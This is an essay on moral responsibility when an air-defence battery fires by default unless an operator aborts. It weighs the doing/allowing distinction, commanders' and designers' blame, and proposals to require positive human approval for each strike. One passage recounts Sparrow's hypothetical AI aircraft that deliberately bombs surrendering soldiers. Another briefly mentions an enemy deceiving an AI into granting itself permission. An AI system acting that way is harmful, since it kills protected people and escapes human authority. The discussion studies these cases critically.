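On McMahan's account, removing a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if the person who removes it also provided it, and if the barrier either needs more from that person to keep working or is not yet in operation. A seems to do harm by this test, even if we treat A and the people who installed the approval check as one team, because the check needs no effort from A and is already holding back the launch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that these conditions might count a hangman who owns the trapdoor as merely allowing a death, since keeping it shut uses the hangman's property. An army could say the same about its own safety check, but this would be a poor excuse in both cases.

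Woollard also thinks it matters whose barrier it is. In 2008 she suggested that removing a barrier is part of the fatal sequence if the barrier is not the agent's own and is in use to prevent the harm. A gun's sear qualifies because its function is to stop the gun from going off, and the approval check also qualifies. Woollard's *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (2019) describes a boulder rolling towards a trapped man, Victor, with a parked car in the way. Bob does harm to Victor if he drives off in Victor's car, but merely allows it if the car is Bob's own. By this reasoning, it matters a great deal whether the pilot has some claim to the approval check. A friendly pilot plausibly does, because one purpose of requiring approval is to protect friendly aircraft, and pilots rely on it when they fly within range of the battery.

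The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as a separate category, worse than allowing harm but less bad than doing it. In their sense, people enable harm when something they did was relevant to it but no complete causal process links the action to the harm. For example, Sue enables harm if a cart is rolling towards Bill and she removes a rock that would have stopped it. But if the cart is standing still with the rock holding its wheel, Sue does harm by removing the rock, because this releases stored energy. A's launch is more like the second case, because it releases the energy stored in the missile's fuel. Woollard objects that Barry and Øverland don't explain what releasing energy has in common with transferring it. She adds that some sequences have links that are not physical, such as a registrar pronouncing a couple married. Approving a strike is a little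 like such a pronouncement, so a broader account of the links is unlikely to show that A only enabled the harm.

All of these philosophers can therefore say that A does harm, and Schaffer's point is more of a problem for Foot's original wording than for the asymmetry. They would disagree about a design in which the battery launches by itself and the interceptor destroys itself in flight unless the operator confirms the target. Confirming would remove a barrier to an interceptor already on its way to the pilot. Quinn would call this doing harm, Barry and Øverland would probably call it enabling, and Rickless would call it allowing. An operator's blame could then depend on a design choice and an unsettled question in philosophy, which would be an awkward basis for an inquiry.

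Barriers also affect whether aborting counts as enabling harm or only allowing it. If the track is a real missile, B removes the base's protection by aborting the interceptor. Suppose this is enabling harm, and enabling counts twice as heavily as allowing. In the earlier calculation, B should then let the weapon fire if the chance of a missile is over one in three, instead of one in two. By McMahan's conditions, however, B may only be allowing harm, because B's own side supplied the interceptor and it is not yet in operation. The threshold would then stay at one in two.

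### The operator who switched the system on

In the example so far, B finds a countdown already running. But someone had to switch the battery to exception mode, and it may have been B, on a commander's orders.

Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna have both written about people who let themselves do harm. In Hanna's best-known case, a woman spends the morning poisoning a teapot from which someone drinks every afternoon, and she can still warn the victim. Keeping quiet makes the poisoning a killing, though her silence is not itself a killing.

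Hanna uses two cases to test how bad the woman's silence is. In the first, she can either warn the victim or save two strangers from drowning. If her silence would merely allow one death, she ought to save the two. Yet it seems she ought to warn the victim. In the second, two people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them only by running over somebody trapped on the road. If keeping quiet were as bad as killing, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing two, and ought to run over the one. Yet it seems she must not. Hanna concludes that letting oneself do harm is worse than merely allowing harm but not as bad as doing it.

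Persson doubts that anyone can defend this middle position. In his example, your finger is on a trigger and you feel a spasm coming that will fire the gun and kill someone unless you suppress it. He can't see why it should matter that the threat comes from inside your body. He also sees no reason for people to care more about their own violations of rights than about everybody else's, and doing so strikes him as self-indulgent. Woollard, in a review of Persson's book, replies that present conduct comes first because it is what a person is deciding when they deliberate. Past conduct still counts, so people must make greater sacrifices for those they have put in danger. The reason Unruh gives for this in *Letting Climate Change* is that someone who wrongs other people by exposing them to a threat owes them special help. This obligation puts them ahead of strangers but doesn't permit killing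 an innocent person to save them.

The shift at B's battery could go two ways. In one version, Early B switched on exception mode at dawn and is still on watch when the countdown starts. In the other, Late B came on watch ten minutes earlier, with the mode already on. Both see the same display, and neither aborts.

Early B, like the poisoner, set up the threat. Unruh mentions someone who starts a threat while making sure of a later chance to avert it, which fairly describes switching on exception mode. But Early B was trying to protect a base, and no friendly pilot would have been in danger if the software had worked. A closer match is Unruh's blameless poisoner, who used arsenic because somebody had mislabelled the sugar jar. Unruh thinks that once this poisoner learns of the mistake, she should still go back to help the tea drinkers before helping strangers. If so, Early B can have a special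 obligation to the pilot without having been wrong to switch the system on.

Hanna's tests also apply to the battery. Suppose a fire breaks out during the countdown, and B has time either to abort the shot or to drag two unconscious colleagues to safety. Leaving aside the duties of the job, Late B ought to save the two colleagues, but Early B seems to have a reason to put the pilot first. It would still be wrong for Early B to deliberately kill a mechanic to save two pilots.

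If there is no fire, and neither operator has anything more important to do than press "abort", Early B ignores a stronger reason to abort than Late B does and is somewhat more to blame. The difference seems small, since it would be strange for an operator's blame to depend much on when the aircraft appeared.

The operators' earlier choices may matter more. Unruh says that someone prone to drunk driving should book a taxi before going out, even an expensive one. Similarly, Early B should not have switched on exception mode at the end of a sleepless night without arranging for someone else to watch the display. Late B should not have accepted the console in that state either. If Late B was free to return the battery to consent mode at the handover but chose not to, Late B is much closer to Early B than to a bystander.

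The shift change also raises the question of which agent let itself do harm. Unruh thinks that an agent can let itself do harm only if it created the threat, but that this agent may be an institution. A government that funds coal-fired power stations and fails to act on climate change 50 years later lets itself do harm, even if its members have all changed. A city council that bought faulty railway switchboards lets itself do harm by not replacing them, but a pressure group that played no part in the purchase only allows harm if it fails to press for new ones. Late B, as an individual, is like the pressure group. The unit that runs the battery from one watch to the next is more like the council, so it can let itself shoot down the pilot even if nobody on watch helped switch the system on.

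### What the post adds

However, the army put Late B at the console to stop bad shots, and anyone who takes that job owes the pilot more than a bystander would.

A duty like this can make allowing harm appalling without turning it into doing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents who let their children die by failing to feed them, which is worse than many killings. The entry also warns against letting moral judgements decide what counts as killing. If "killing" just meant the worse way of being involved in a death, the claim that killing is worse than letting die would be trivially true.

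The duty removes much of what made allowing harm easier to justify. B can't complain of interference that B agreed to, and can't always rely on the lower standard of evidence. Suppose the orders are to stop any shot at a track that is less than 75 per cent likely to be a missile. If B lets the weapon fire at 60 per cent, B has broken the orders, just as A would by approving the shot.

But A also has a post, with a duty to check the display before approving, so duty adds to the blame in both cases. Suppose one lifeguard holds a swimmer under and another watches from the chair as a swimmer sinks. Both have betrayed people they were there to protect, but only the first has drowned anyone. Someone who thought killing was worse than letting die before hearing about their jobs has no obvious reason to change their mind.

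The operator's post might undermine the asymmetry altogether. Woollard allows that an absence can be part of a sequence if it goes against what people normally presuppose. An actor's failure to turn up may be an example. If everybody also presupposes that operators will stop bad shots, B's silence might be part of the sequence too. But people normally expect silence from an operator in exception mode, where most shots are supposed to go ahead. One could narrow the presupposition to cases where the display plainly shows a friendly aircraft. Whether B killed the pilot would then depend on how obvious the mistake was, which seems more relevant to B's blame than to what B did.

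Unless an armed force adopts the convention that the operator on watch counts as having fired, the operator's post therefore increases the blame for allowing harm without removing the asymmetry between doing and allowing. A willing B who ignored the airspeed can truthfully say "I only allowed it", but that barely reduces B's blame. It reduces it more for an undecided B who had real doubts, no orders about what to do with them, and a base full of people to protect.

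## The view that commanders and designers carry the responsibility

On this view, the choices that matter most in exception mode come before the countdown. A designer decides that the weapon will fire if nobody responds, how long the operator has to stop it, and what the display shows. A commander then switches the mode on in a particular place, with particular aircraft overhead. By the time Operator B sits down, the designer and the commander have settled most of what will happen if B does nothing.

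Supporters of this view don't have to decide whether B's failure to abort is as bad as A's approval. Someone who thinks B is as much to blame as A can hold that the commander is to blame too. Someone who thinks B only allows the pilot's death can add that the commander did more than allow it by switching on a weapon that fires by default. A stronger version of the view, which is much harder to defend, holds that responsibility leaves the operator and passes to commanders and designers.

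### A drone that fires while its operator is thinking

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, begins an essay for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy with an imaginary strike. A Reaper drone has found enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area, and its software predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone requests authority to strike from its operators. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone attacks without an answer, and six noncombatants die.

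This operator is much like the undecided B, with a veto window of about 14 seconds. Trabucco expects a public argument about whether the operator had meaningful control of the drone, but thinks this is the wrong question. She also asks about the developers, and about the campaign planner who brought the drone into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places.

The details of her example support her. The drone sent a request for approval, which suggests consent mode, but it fired when no answer came. An operator without good training could reasonably have believed that it was safe to take longer, and whoever combined that message with that default made the mistake easy to make. The planner presumably limited strikes to remote areas to protect civilians, but the limit also created the deadline. If the drone launched a missile with one second left, the missile was probably still in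 the air when the vehicle reached the houses, a problem that someone could have foreseen months earlier.

Trabucco divides a weapon's life cycle into three stages. During design and development, engineers choose the type of system and set limits on its behaviour. During operational planning, commanders decide whether to use it in a given environment, and using it in an empty desert or on the open sea poses far less risk to civilians than using it in a city. The operator is involved only in the last stage, tactical planning and engagement, where earlier choices affect how useful the operator's supervision is. For example, an operator may respond differently to a display that reports a 95 per cent probability that the target is an enemy than to one that stresses the 5 per cent chance that it isn't. If B would have aborted on seeing the second display, the designer's choice of wording contributed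 to the pilot's death.

Trabucco is writing about control, though, and treats responsibility as a separate matter. She also declines to locate human control in any single stage. Blaming the planner or the designer requires a further argument that they should have chosen differently. That is easy to show in her scenario because the design is so poor, but many real designs will be reasonable compromises.

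### Choosing in advance which mistakes to risk

Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, goes further in a later essay for the Modern War Institute. He argues that a last-moment human override is the least reliable way to correct a system's errors in combat, because the operator has no more information than the system, has much less capacity to process it, and is subject to stress and fatigue.

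Santoro imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and then a white van appears. Soldiers would look at how it moves, when it arrives and whether it behaves like local traffic. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, programmers can in principle put them into a model, and if they aren't, the soldier's intuition is a poor basis for killing anyone. Santoro answers the possible objection that combat is too unpredictable for any model by arguing that a single person under extreme time pressure has no obvious advantage in novel situations either.

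Every system has to balance the risk of missing threats against the risk of attacking innocent people, and Santoro thinks armed forces should set that balance beforehand instead of leaving it to each operator. Suppose one commander, especially worried about shooting down friendly aircraft, has the battery fire only at tracks more than 80 per cent likely to be missiles, while another sets the threshold at 50 per cent. A track rated at 70 per cent would start a countdown under the second commander but not under the first. So a judgment that someone else made long before can determine whether B ever has a shot to abort.

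This is a good reason to hold commanders responsible for the threshold, but a weaker reason to give up on overrides, because people and software can make different mistakes. At B's battery, for example, a careful operator could have caught the software's mistake from the airspeed. Santoro could fairly reply that the programmers should have included an airspeed check, but programmers won't think of every check. An operator who catches half of the software's mistakes still saves half of the pilots, as long as that operator doesn't also call off too many shots at real missiles. Santoro offers no measurements of how many mistakes operators catch.

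Santoro still gives the operator the job of watching for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements. This would change what B owes the pilot. An operator ordered to monitor the system, and not to second-guess individual shots, might let one bad shot through without doing anything wrong. The people who defined the job that way would then have to answer for the missing check.

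### Weapons as extensions of their users' wills

Wood (2026) argues that people can control even a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the policy loop, in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them. Wood thinks that controlling the policy loop is enough. Suppose a smart thermostat cools an office because its owner is wearing a thick sweater, and a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat has no data about the colleague, but the owner still controlled the temperature and forgot to account for the colleague.

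Wood's military example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Soldiers who understand this can send it into one square of the map at night, when the bulldozer drivers have probably gone home. They can also set it to fire only if several kinds of sensor detect a tank. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what its users want within limits that they understand. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, they still controlled the weapon, though not the outcome, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building knowing that there might be civilians inside. This requires competence, because someone who doesn't know what the weapon confuses with a tank can't reliably extend their will through it.

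If this holds for weapons that nobody can recall, it should also hold for exception mode. A commander who knows that failed transponders confuse the software, and keeps exception mode off while friendly jets are returning, controls the battery whether or not B is awake.

Wood contrasts these weapons with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to defer to a computer. The main example is software that recommends targets for people to approve, which describes Operator A's console fairly well. If A carelessly approves whatever the software recommends, A has handed over the decision, unlike a commander who has thought hard about where and when to use exception mode. So consent mode could involve less human control than exception mode, even though someone presses a button before every shot. Commanders can also offload their wills, for example by leaving exception mode on just because the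 previous commander did.

Wood's account explains control over a risk better than control over a particular death. The commander wanted the battery to destroy missiles and did not want it to shoot down the pilot. The commander's connection to the pilot's death is that they accepted a known chance of something like it happening. If they didn't know about that chance, their responsibility depends on whether they should have known.

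### Whether responsibility moves or multiplies

Miller, who holds operators responsible for failing to override, also has an account of how several people can be responsible for the same killing. In a joint action, each person intentionally does a part, correctly believing that together they will achieve a shared end. Each has that end only because the others have it too. In one of Miller's examples, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies the video and confirms it, their commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. The army might still hold only the commander officially accountable.

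This fits the commander and the willing B, who both want the battery to destroy missiles and depend on each other to do it. It fits less well with an engineer who left the manufacturer five years ago. Miller includes designers and manufacturers, but because they had information about the weapon's unpredictability. Their responsibility therefore depends more on what they knew than on whether they were part of a team with B.

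Miller writes that designers would have "a share" in the responsibility, which may suggest a fixed amount to divide. But the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that a person's responsibility does not shrink just because somebody else is responsible as well. On his view, responsibility differs from a fixed sum that a court awards to the pilot's family, where every pound the commander pays is one that B doesn't have to.

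We can test this by changing the commander's conduct and keeping B's the same. Suppose the commander switches on exception mode because intelligence reports say that a mass attack is coming. B has 20 seconds to abort, notices the low airspeed and doesn't bother to think about it. Now suppose there were no such reports, and the commander invented them in order to go to bed early. B believes and does the same things as before. The second commander is seriously to blame, while the first may not be. If there were a fixed amount of blame for the pilot's death, B would have to be less to blame under the second commander. That is hard to believe, because B had the same evidence and the same chance to abort in both cases.

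A commander's choices sometimes make B less blameworthy, but B's blame does not transfer to the commander. Suppose the commander orders B to run two consoles, and B misses the announcement while working at the other one. B would have the same excuse if B had two consoles because a colleague had just collapsed with a heart attack, yet nobody else would be to blame. B is less blameworthy in both cases because B had less control, while the commander is blameworthy for giving a bad order. These often happen together, so blame can seem to pass from one person to the other.

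It is less clear whether people are less responsible for a result that needed other people's contributions. Some philosophers think that if two bullets are needed to kill someone, each shooter is less responsible than one whose single bullet would have been enough. B's silence led to the pilot's death only because a commander had switched on exception mode, so perhaps B is less responsible than a lone killer. But the result in A's case also depended on other people, including the programmers whose software misidentified the aircraft, so any reduction in B's responsibility on these grounds would support a similar reduction in A's.

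In consent mode, the commander's decision leads to a launch only if somebody approves the strike, while in exception mode it leads to a launch unless somebody intervenes. This is a good reason to think that exception mode adds to the commander's responsibility, but it does not reduce B's.

More responsibility doesn't always mean more blame. In the invented war with 1,000 tracks, the system in exception mode fired at every missile, but also at about two friendly aircraft. A commander who chose that mode so that every missile would be fired at, and had no better option, is responsible for the launches at friendly aircraft but may not deserve any blame for them.

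### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The best-known objection is that some weapons may leave nobody to hold responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for doing this, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners. Sparrow asks who should be put on trial for the bombing.

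The programmers might be to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets. And if it learns from experience, it may make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the commanding officer also becomes less fair the more the machine chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense either, because it can't suffer in the way that punishment requires. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to be fully responsible. He argues that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death.

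This is a serious worry about the aircraft in the example, but it doesn't apply much to B's battery. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense of being somewhat unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and the officer who ordered the firing is responsible. A battery that compares tracks with stored profiles seems to be this kind of weapon.

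Sparrow also thinks that requiring human approval would avoid the problem until combat became too fast for people. But he adds that a version of it arises even when a person makes the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot who fires based on icons that a computer has produced from radar data. If the computer was wrong, it is unclear how much we can blame the pilot. Operator A relies on software in the same way, so if there is a gap in responsibility with Operator B, there is probably one with A too.

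Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that armies already know how to assign responsibility for dangerous agents with poor moral judgement. His example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who murdered a 14-year-old girl and her family. Green had already told several people, including his battalion commander, that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that Green's superiors should have known he couldn't be trusted to kill only legitimate targets, and should have limited his duties. Their failure doesn't excuse Green, and it would have been negligent even if he had never killed anyone.

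A commander using a weapon with no moral understanding has a similar duty and must find out what it can't do and restrict its use accordingly. In the 1970s, the US Navy introduced Captor, a mine that launched a torpedo when it detected what sounded like a Soviet submarine. No such system is free of errors, so Schieman holds the commanders responsible for where and when they laid it. He notes that the Navy similarly restricts Aegis, generally keeping its fully automatic mode for last-ditch defence.

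Sparrow complains that this is unfair to commanders, and Schieman answers "so much the worse for fairness". This dismisses the complaint too quickly. Green's superiors had plenty of warning, but a commander might have had none about a rare software fault. Suppose the commander read the test reports, asked which friendly aircraft would be nearby and limited the mode to a narrow sector, and an unknown fault killed the pilot anyway. Schieman judges commanders by what they should have known, and by that standard this commander did nothing wrong. It seems better to accept that nobody is to blame for some deaths, as people already do when a well-maintained aircraft crashes.

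Other replies rely on military institutions. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command solves the problem because it already spreads responsibility across ranks. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. This would guarantee the pilot's family someone to hold to account. But a person can agree to take the blame without deserving it, so the arrangement wouldn't establish who had acted badly.

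In a policy note, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) replies more directly that there is no moral responsibility gap, because leaders who knowingly deploy an unpredictable weapon are responsible for the bad results. In his later article, he says only that there is "arguably" no gap. Miller also suggests preventing weapons from learning during a mission, to make them more predictable, and Wood's argument excludes weapons that learn in the field. Those are the weapons that worry Sparrow most, so the three disagree less than it first appears.

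### Many hands and distant designers

Even when people understand how a machine works, it can be hard to find anyone to blame if many people each contributed a little. Writers on technology and organisations call this the problem of many hands. One engineer wrote the classification rules for B's battery, another designed the display, a procurement officer accepted the test results and a commander chose the mode. Perhaps each of them assumed that somebody else had checked what happens when a transponder fails. Each mistake might be minor and forgivable, even though together they caused a pilot's death.

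Trabucco sees the number of people involved as an opportunity, since everyone who helps make or deploy the weapon can build in some control. This is useful advice before a strike but doesn't help an investigator afterwards. Miller points out that institutions can create responsibilities that nobody had before. For example, an armed force could require a named officer to watch operators try to use the veto window and then approve its length. If the window later proved far too short, that officer couldn't say that checking it was somebody else's job.

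Without such arrangements, there will be some deaths for which nobody deserves serious blame. This seems paradoxical only if every wrongful death involves a fixed amount of blame that must be assigned to someone. Such deaths may still be a good reason to change how the people involved are organised.

Designers can be to blame for a strike even if they know nothing about it and retired years before it. A mechanic who fits brakes that he knows will fail in the rain is to blame when they do, even though he doesn't know who will crash. A designer's blame depends on whether they knew, or should have known, that the software made this kind of mistake. Santoro would judge engineers much as the armed forces judge soldiers, by distinguishing honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who followed established protocols in good faith is much less to blame than one who ignored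 a known fault.

Sparrow suggests that manufacturers aren't to blame for a limitation they disclosed to the people who bought or deployed the weapon. This is partly right, because a commander who knows about a fault can work around it. But if the designers could easily have fixed the fault and instead described it deep in a long manual, they still did something wrong.

Another argument for excusing the designer for the pilot's death would also excuse a B who spends the watch looking at a phone. On this argument, the designer is to blame for the bad design but not for the death, because the design would have been just as bad if no friendly aircraft had come near. B's inattention would also have been just as bad in that case.

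### The moral crumple zone

An inquiry may still blame the operator, whatever philosophers conclude. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people can wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over the system's behaviour. A notice from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

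B could easily become one. The battery's log will show that B had an abort button and did not press it, which anyone can quickly understand. Finding out why the software misidentified the aircraft could take months, and the answer might be secret or embarrassing to the people who bought the system. A manufacturer could cite the abort button as evidence that a human was in charge, even if the veto window lasted only half a second and gave the pilot almost no protection.

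Elish warns about misplaced blame, so applying the warning requires an independent view of how much control the operator had. The warning doesn't excuse an Operator B who had 20 seconds and ignored the airspeed. It can also apply to consent mode, since an Operator A who has to approve a new track every second could be a crumple zone too. So could a junior commander who has to use the mode headquarters prescribes. Sparrow's worry about officers taking the blame for machines they didn't control is much the same problem at a higher rank.

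### What the commander and designer must know and choose

The commander and the designer can each be blameworthy for B's strike without knowing about this particular pilot. Each would need to have known about a more general danger, or to be at fault for not knowing, and to have made a bad choice despite it.

For the commander:

- **Knowledge:** the software could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, friendly aircraft were likely to fly within range, and the crew might not catch the mistake in time.
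- **Choice:** to switch on exception mode, or leave it on, when consent mode or a narrower use of exception mode would have protected the base well enough. Giving B a second console without good reason would also count, as would ordering B to let doubtful shots go ahead when the threat didn't justify it.

For the designer:

- **Knowledge:** the software made this kind of mistake, buyers would use exception mode near friendly aircraft, and operators would depend on the display to notice anything wrong.
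- **Choice:** to leave a fault that they could reasonably have fixed, or to hide it from the buyers. They might also have made the veto window shorter than it had to be, buried the airspeed in a corner of the display, or made firing the default without making that obvious to the operator.

In the original example, B has 20 seconds and the airspeed is on the display, so the veto window and the display look acceptable. But the battery's computer also had the airspeed, and its software still classed the aircraft as a missile. A designer who knew about this flaw and did nothing is to blame. The same software also misled Operator A, so that part of the designer's blame does not depend on the firing mode. Exception mode also makes the designer responsible for the default, the veto window and how the system announces a countdown. The mode makes a bigger difference to the commander's responsibility,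 because switching it on meant that a software error would kill the pilot unless B intervened.

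## The view that every strike needs a positive act of approval

On this view, armed forces should not put anyone in Operator B's position. A veto window gives B a chance to judge the shot, but the weapon fires even if B doesn't use it. Supporters want weapons that cannot fire until someone has decided to fire them. No operator could then let a strike happen by doing nothing, so inquiries would never have to decide how much blame such inaction deserves.

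This view is about which weapons to allow, so it is compatible with either answer to the question about blame. Supporters who think failing to abort is as bad as approving can object that exception mode makes it far too easy to do something that bad. Those who think B only allows the pilot's death can object that exception mode lets an army kill people while everyone at the console truthfully says they only allowed it. Supporters can also agree that commanders and designers carry much of the responsibility, since they are the ones who would have to give up exception mode.

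### A positive human action

The British campaign group Article 36 set out an early version of this view in November 2013, in a memorandum for diplomats preparing for UN talks on autonomous weapons. It listed the requirements for meaningful human control over an individual attack. Operators and planners should have enough information about the target, the area around it, the reason the system suggested it and the weapon's likely effects. Starting the attack should require a positive action by a human operator. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for the results.

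B's battery launches without any action from B, so it fails this test unless somebody else's action counts. The commander who switched on exception mode at dawn has a weak case for having supplied that action, because the memorandum concerned individual attacks and the commander knew nothing about this one at the time. If switching on the mode were enough, a soldier who lays a mine would have decided to attack whoever steps on it a year later. The commander has a better case if the radar already shows missiles on their way and exception mode stays on for only the two minutes needed to deal with them.

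A positive action doesn't guarantee judgement, since the careless A presses "approve" by reflex, and this is a good reason to ask for information as well. But requiring a positive action does stop a weapon from firing while its operator is asleep, distracted or unable to decide. It also makes the battery's log more useful to an investigator, because a record that A pressed "approve" is evidence that A was at least at the console, while a record that B did nothing leaves open that B might have been willing, undecided or inattentive.

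### Sharkey's levels of control

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ranked five levels of human control over attacks in *Staying in the Loop* (2016):

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
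4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

Operator A works at level 3 and Operator B at level 4. Sharkey rejects level 4 partly because a short time to veto does nothing to encourage B to identify the target and strengthens automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over other evidence. Sharkey also draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of the quick, automatic thinking that people rely on when they have little time, which tends to suppress doubt and overlook missing evidence. If the display shows "missile", B may look only for signs that the label is right.

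Sharkey also objects on legal grounds. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether that person is one. In exception mode, if the operator is still in doubt when the countdown ends, the weapon fires, and the operator has attacked or at least has let the weapon attack. The rule would not protect the friendly pilot, who is a combatant, but it would matter a great deal if the aircraft were an airliner.

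However, Sharkey also rejects level 3, because people who only have to approve a computer's choice are prone to automation bias too. He would accept level 2 only if operators had enough time to deliberate, and he prefers level 1. His psychological argument is therefore a poor reason to choose A's console over B's, since both operators have 20 seconds and a display that recommends one target. His legal argument does favour A's console, because the operator's doubts prevent a launch there but not at B's.

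### A minimum of five seconds

Some recent proposals would design weapons to give operators time to think. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by Jacqueline Viteznik of the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a naval intelligence officer whose console identifies an enemy attack craft with 94 per cent confidence. She has time to read the figure, but not to ask what the other 6 per cent contains or whether the radio signals really come from the vessel in the satellite picture. She authorises the strike and the system logs her approval. The officer takes the positive action that consent mode requires, but she exercises very little judgement.

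Viteznik wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. These drivers understand almost nothing of their situation in under three seconds and keep learning more until about seven. For an upper limit, Viteznik cites research in which soldiers became worse at telling friend from foe when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds. The comparison is weak because those soldiers had old information, while an operator waiting at a live display gets newer information.

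The minimum time would not apply to weapons that intercept incoming munitions, such as Trophy, which protects vehicles from rockets within milliseconds. Commanders could waive the minimum when they had an operational need, or require a longer one.

At A's console, disabling the approval button for the first five seconds would prevent approval by reflex, but the new rule would not require anyone to press a button. Viteznik complains that current American policy could allow a machine to act on its own recommendation without human approval. The new rule would allow this too, as long as the machine waited five seconds before firing, and B's battery already waits 20.

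The five-second minimum also applies to each engagement separately, so if 12 countdowns start together, the operator has an average of less than half a second to consider each one. Even with a single target, Viteznik accepts that the Patriot operator in the 2003 Tornado shootdown had nearly twice the proposed minimum and that this wasn't enough. The proposal would rule out the shortest veto windows but leave most of the problem in place.

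### A pause that ends in inaction

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, is more concerned with what happens when time runs out. Oktenli argues that if a machine finishes an action before anyone can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority, and the commander has to answer for a decision they never made. Oktenli would make the system pause before any high-stakes action and abort unless it receives authority within a fixed time, rather than carry on "because no one said no".

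At B's battery, this would change only what happens when the countdown ends. The software would still class the aircraft as a missile, announce an engagement and count down from 20 seconds, but the battery would drop the engagement unless someone had confirmed the shot by zero. It would therefore be in consent mode with a deadline. Of the three Bs, only the willing one would still shoot down the pilot, by pressing a button as A does.

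This works only if "authority" means a person's approval of the particular shot. Suppose the battery checked only that a commander had activated it that morning and that the track was inside a permitted area. It could pass with nobody at the console, so it would still fire by default. Oktenli avoids this problem for the most dangerous actions by requiring a human to authorise any strike that risks irreversible harm, such as an attack near protected civilian infrastructure by a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target). The system could still collect sensor data or reposition itself without authorisation.

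Oktenli would also put the authority check outside the AI system, so that an enemy who deceived the AI could not get it to grant itself permission. The system would hand over to a person whenever its proposed action didn't match its assessment. At B's battery, an airspeed too low for the supposed missile could trigger a handover, if a designer had built in a check for that mismatch.

But requiring approval for every shot gives the enemy another way to get past a missile defense battery. If they jam the link between the operator and the launcher, or send more missiles than the operator can approve shots against, the battery will hold fire while missiles arrive.

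### When approval comes too late

Suppose 12 missiles are heading for the base, and the battery has 20 seconds in total to launch an interceptor at each. The operator needs four seconds to check and approve each launch. In consent mode, the battery fires at five missiles and seven get through unopposed, while in exception mode it fires at all 12.

Requiring approval can do much more harm over a whole war. In the invented war with 1,000 tracks, consent mode left 98 missiles unopposed, while exception mode fired at about two friendly aircraft. Suppose each unopposed missile kills one person at the base and each shot at a friendly aircraft kills its pilot. If killing is no worse than letting die, the comparison is between 98 deaths and two. If killing is three times as bad, it is between 98 and six. The two modes would be equally bad only if killing were about 49 times as bad as letting die.

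The same arithmetic can favour consent mode. If only 20 of the 1,000 tracks were missiles and 980 were friendly aircraft, consent mode would let about two missiles through, while exception mode would fire at about 98 friendly aircraft. So the argument from speed supports exception mode during a missile attack, but it doesn't justify leaving that mode on all day.

Supporters of positive approval can try to reduce the delay by adding operators, or by letting one operator approve a whole group of missiles with a single press. More operators would help if the army has them. Group approval is quicker, but the operator would be judging the group rather than each target, so a friendly aircraft that the software had included would get little more protection than in exception mode.

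Inquiries still have to judge omissions under consent mode. Suppose A is looking at a phone while a real missile approaches. The battery waits for approval, and the missile kills people at the base. A has allowed their deaths, and since A's job was to protect them, this may be as serious a failure as B's would be if B were looking at a phone while the battery shot down the pilot. If A instead hesitates because they are undecided, an inquiry needs to make the same kind of allowance as it would for B hesitating over a friendly aircraft.

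A supporter could reply that the enemy killed the people at the base, whereas B's own side killed the pilot, and an army is responsible first for what its own weapons do. This is a reason to give the pilot's death extra weight. But the people at the base also trusted the army to protect them, so it is hard to see how the extra weight could be near 49 to one.

At UN talks in early September 2026, Singapore cited the speed of missiles to argue against continuous human control. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate describes an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, and doubts that a human could intervene meaningfully while it operates. Supporters of positive approval can agree with much of this, since they already argue that a veto window adds no human judgement if nobody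 can intervene meaningfully. But Singapore would still use the weapon, so any judgement about it would have to come beforehand, while a strict supporter of positive approval would have to let some missiles through.

### When defenders accept firing by default

Few defenders of exception mode want it everywhere. They usually mean a weapon that fires at objects, defends against incoming fire in a place with few civilians, and has an abort that works.

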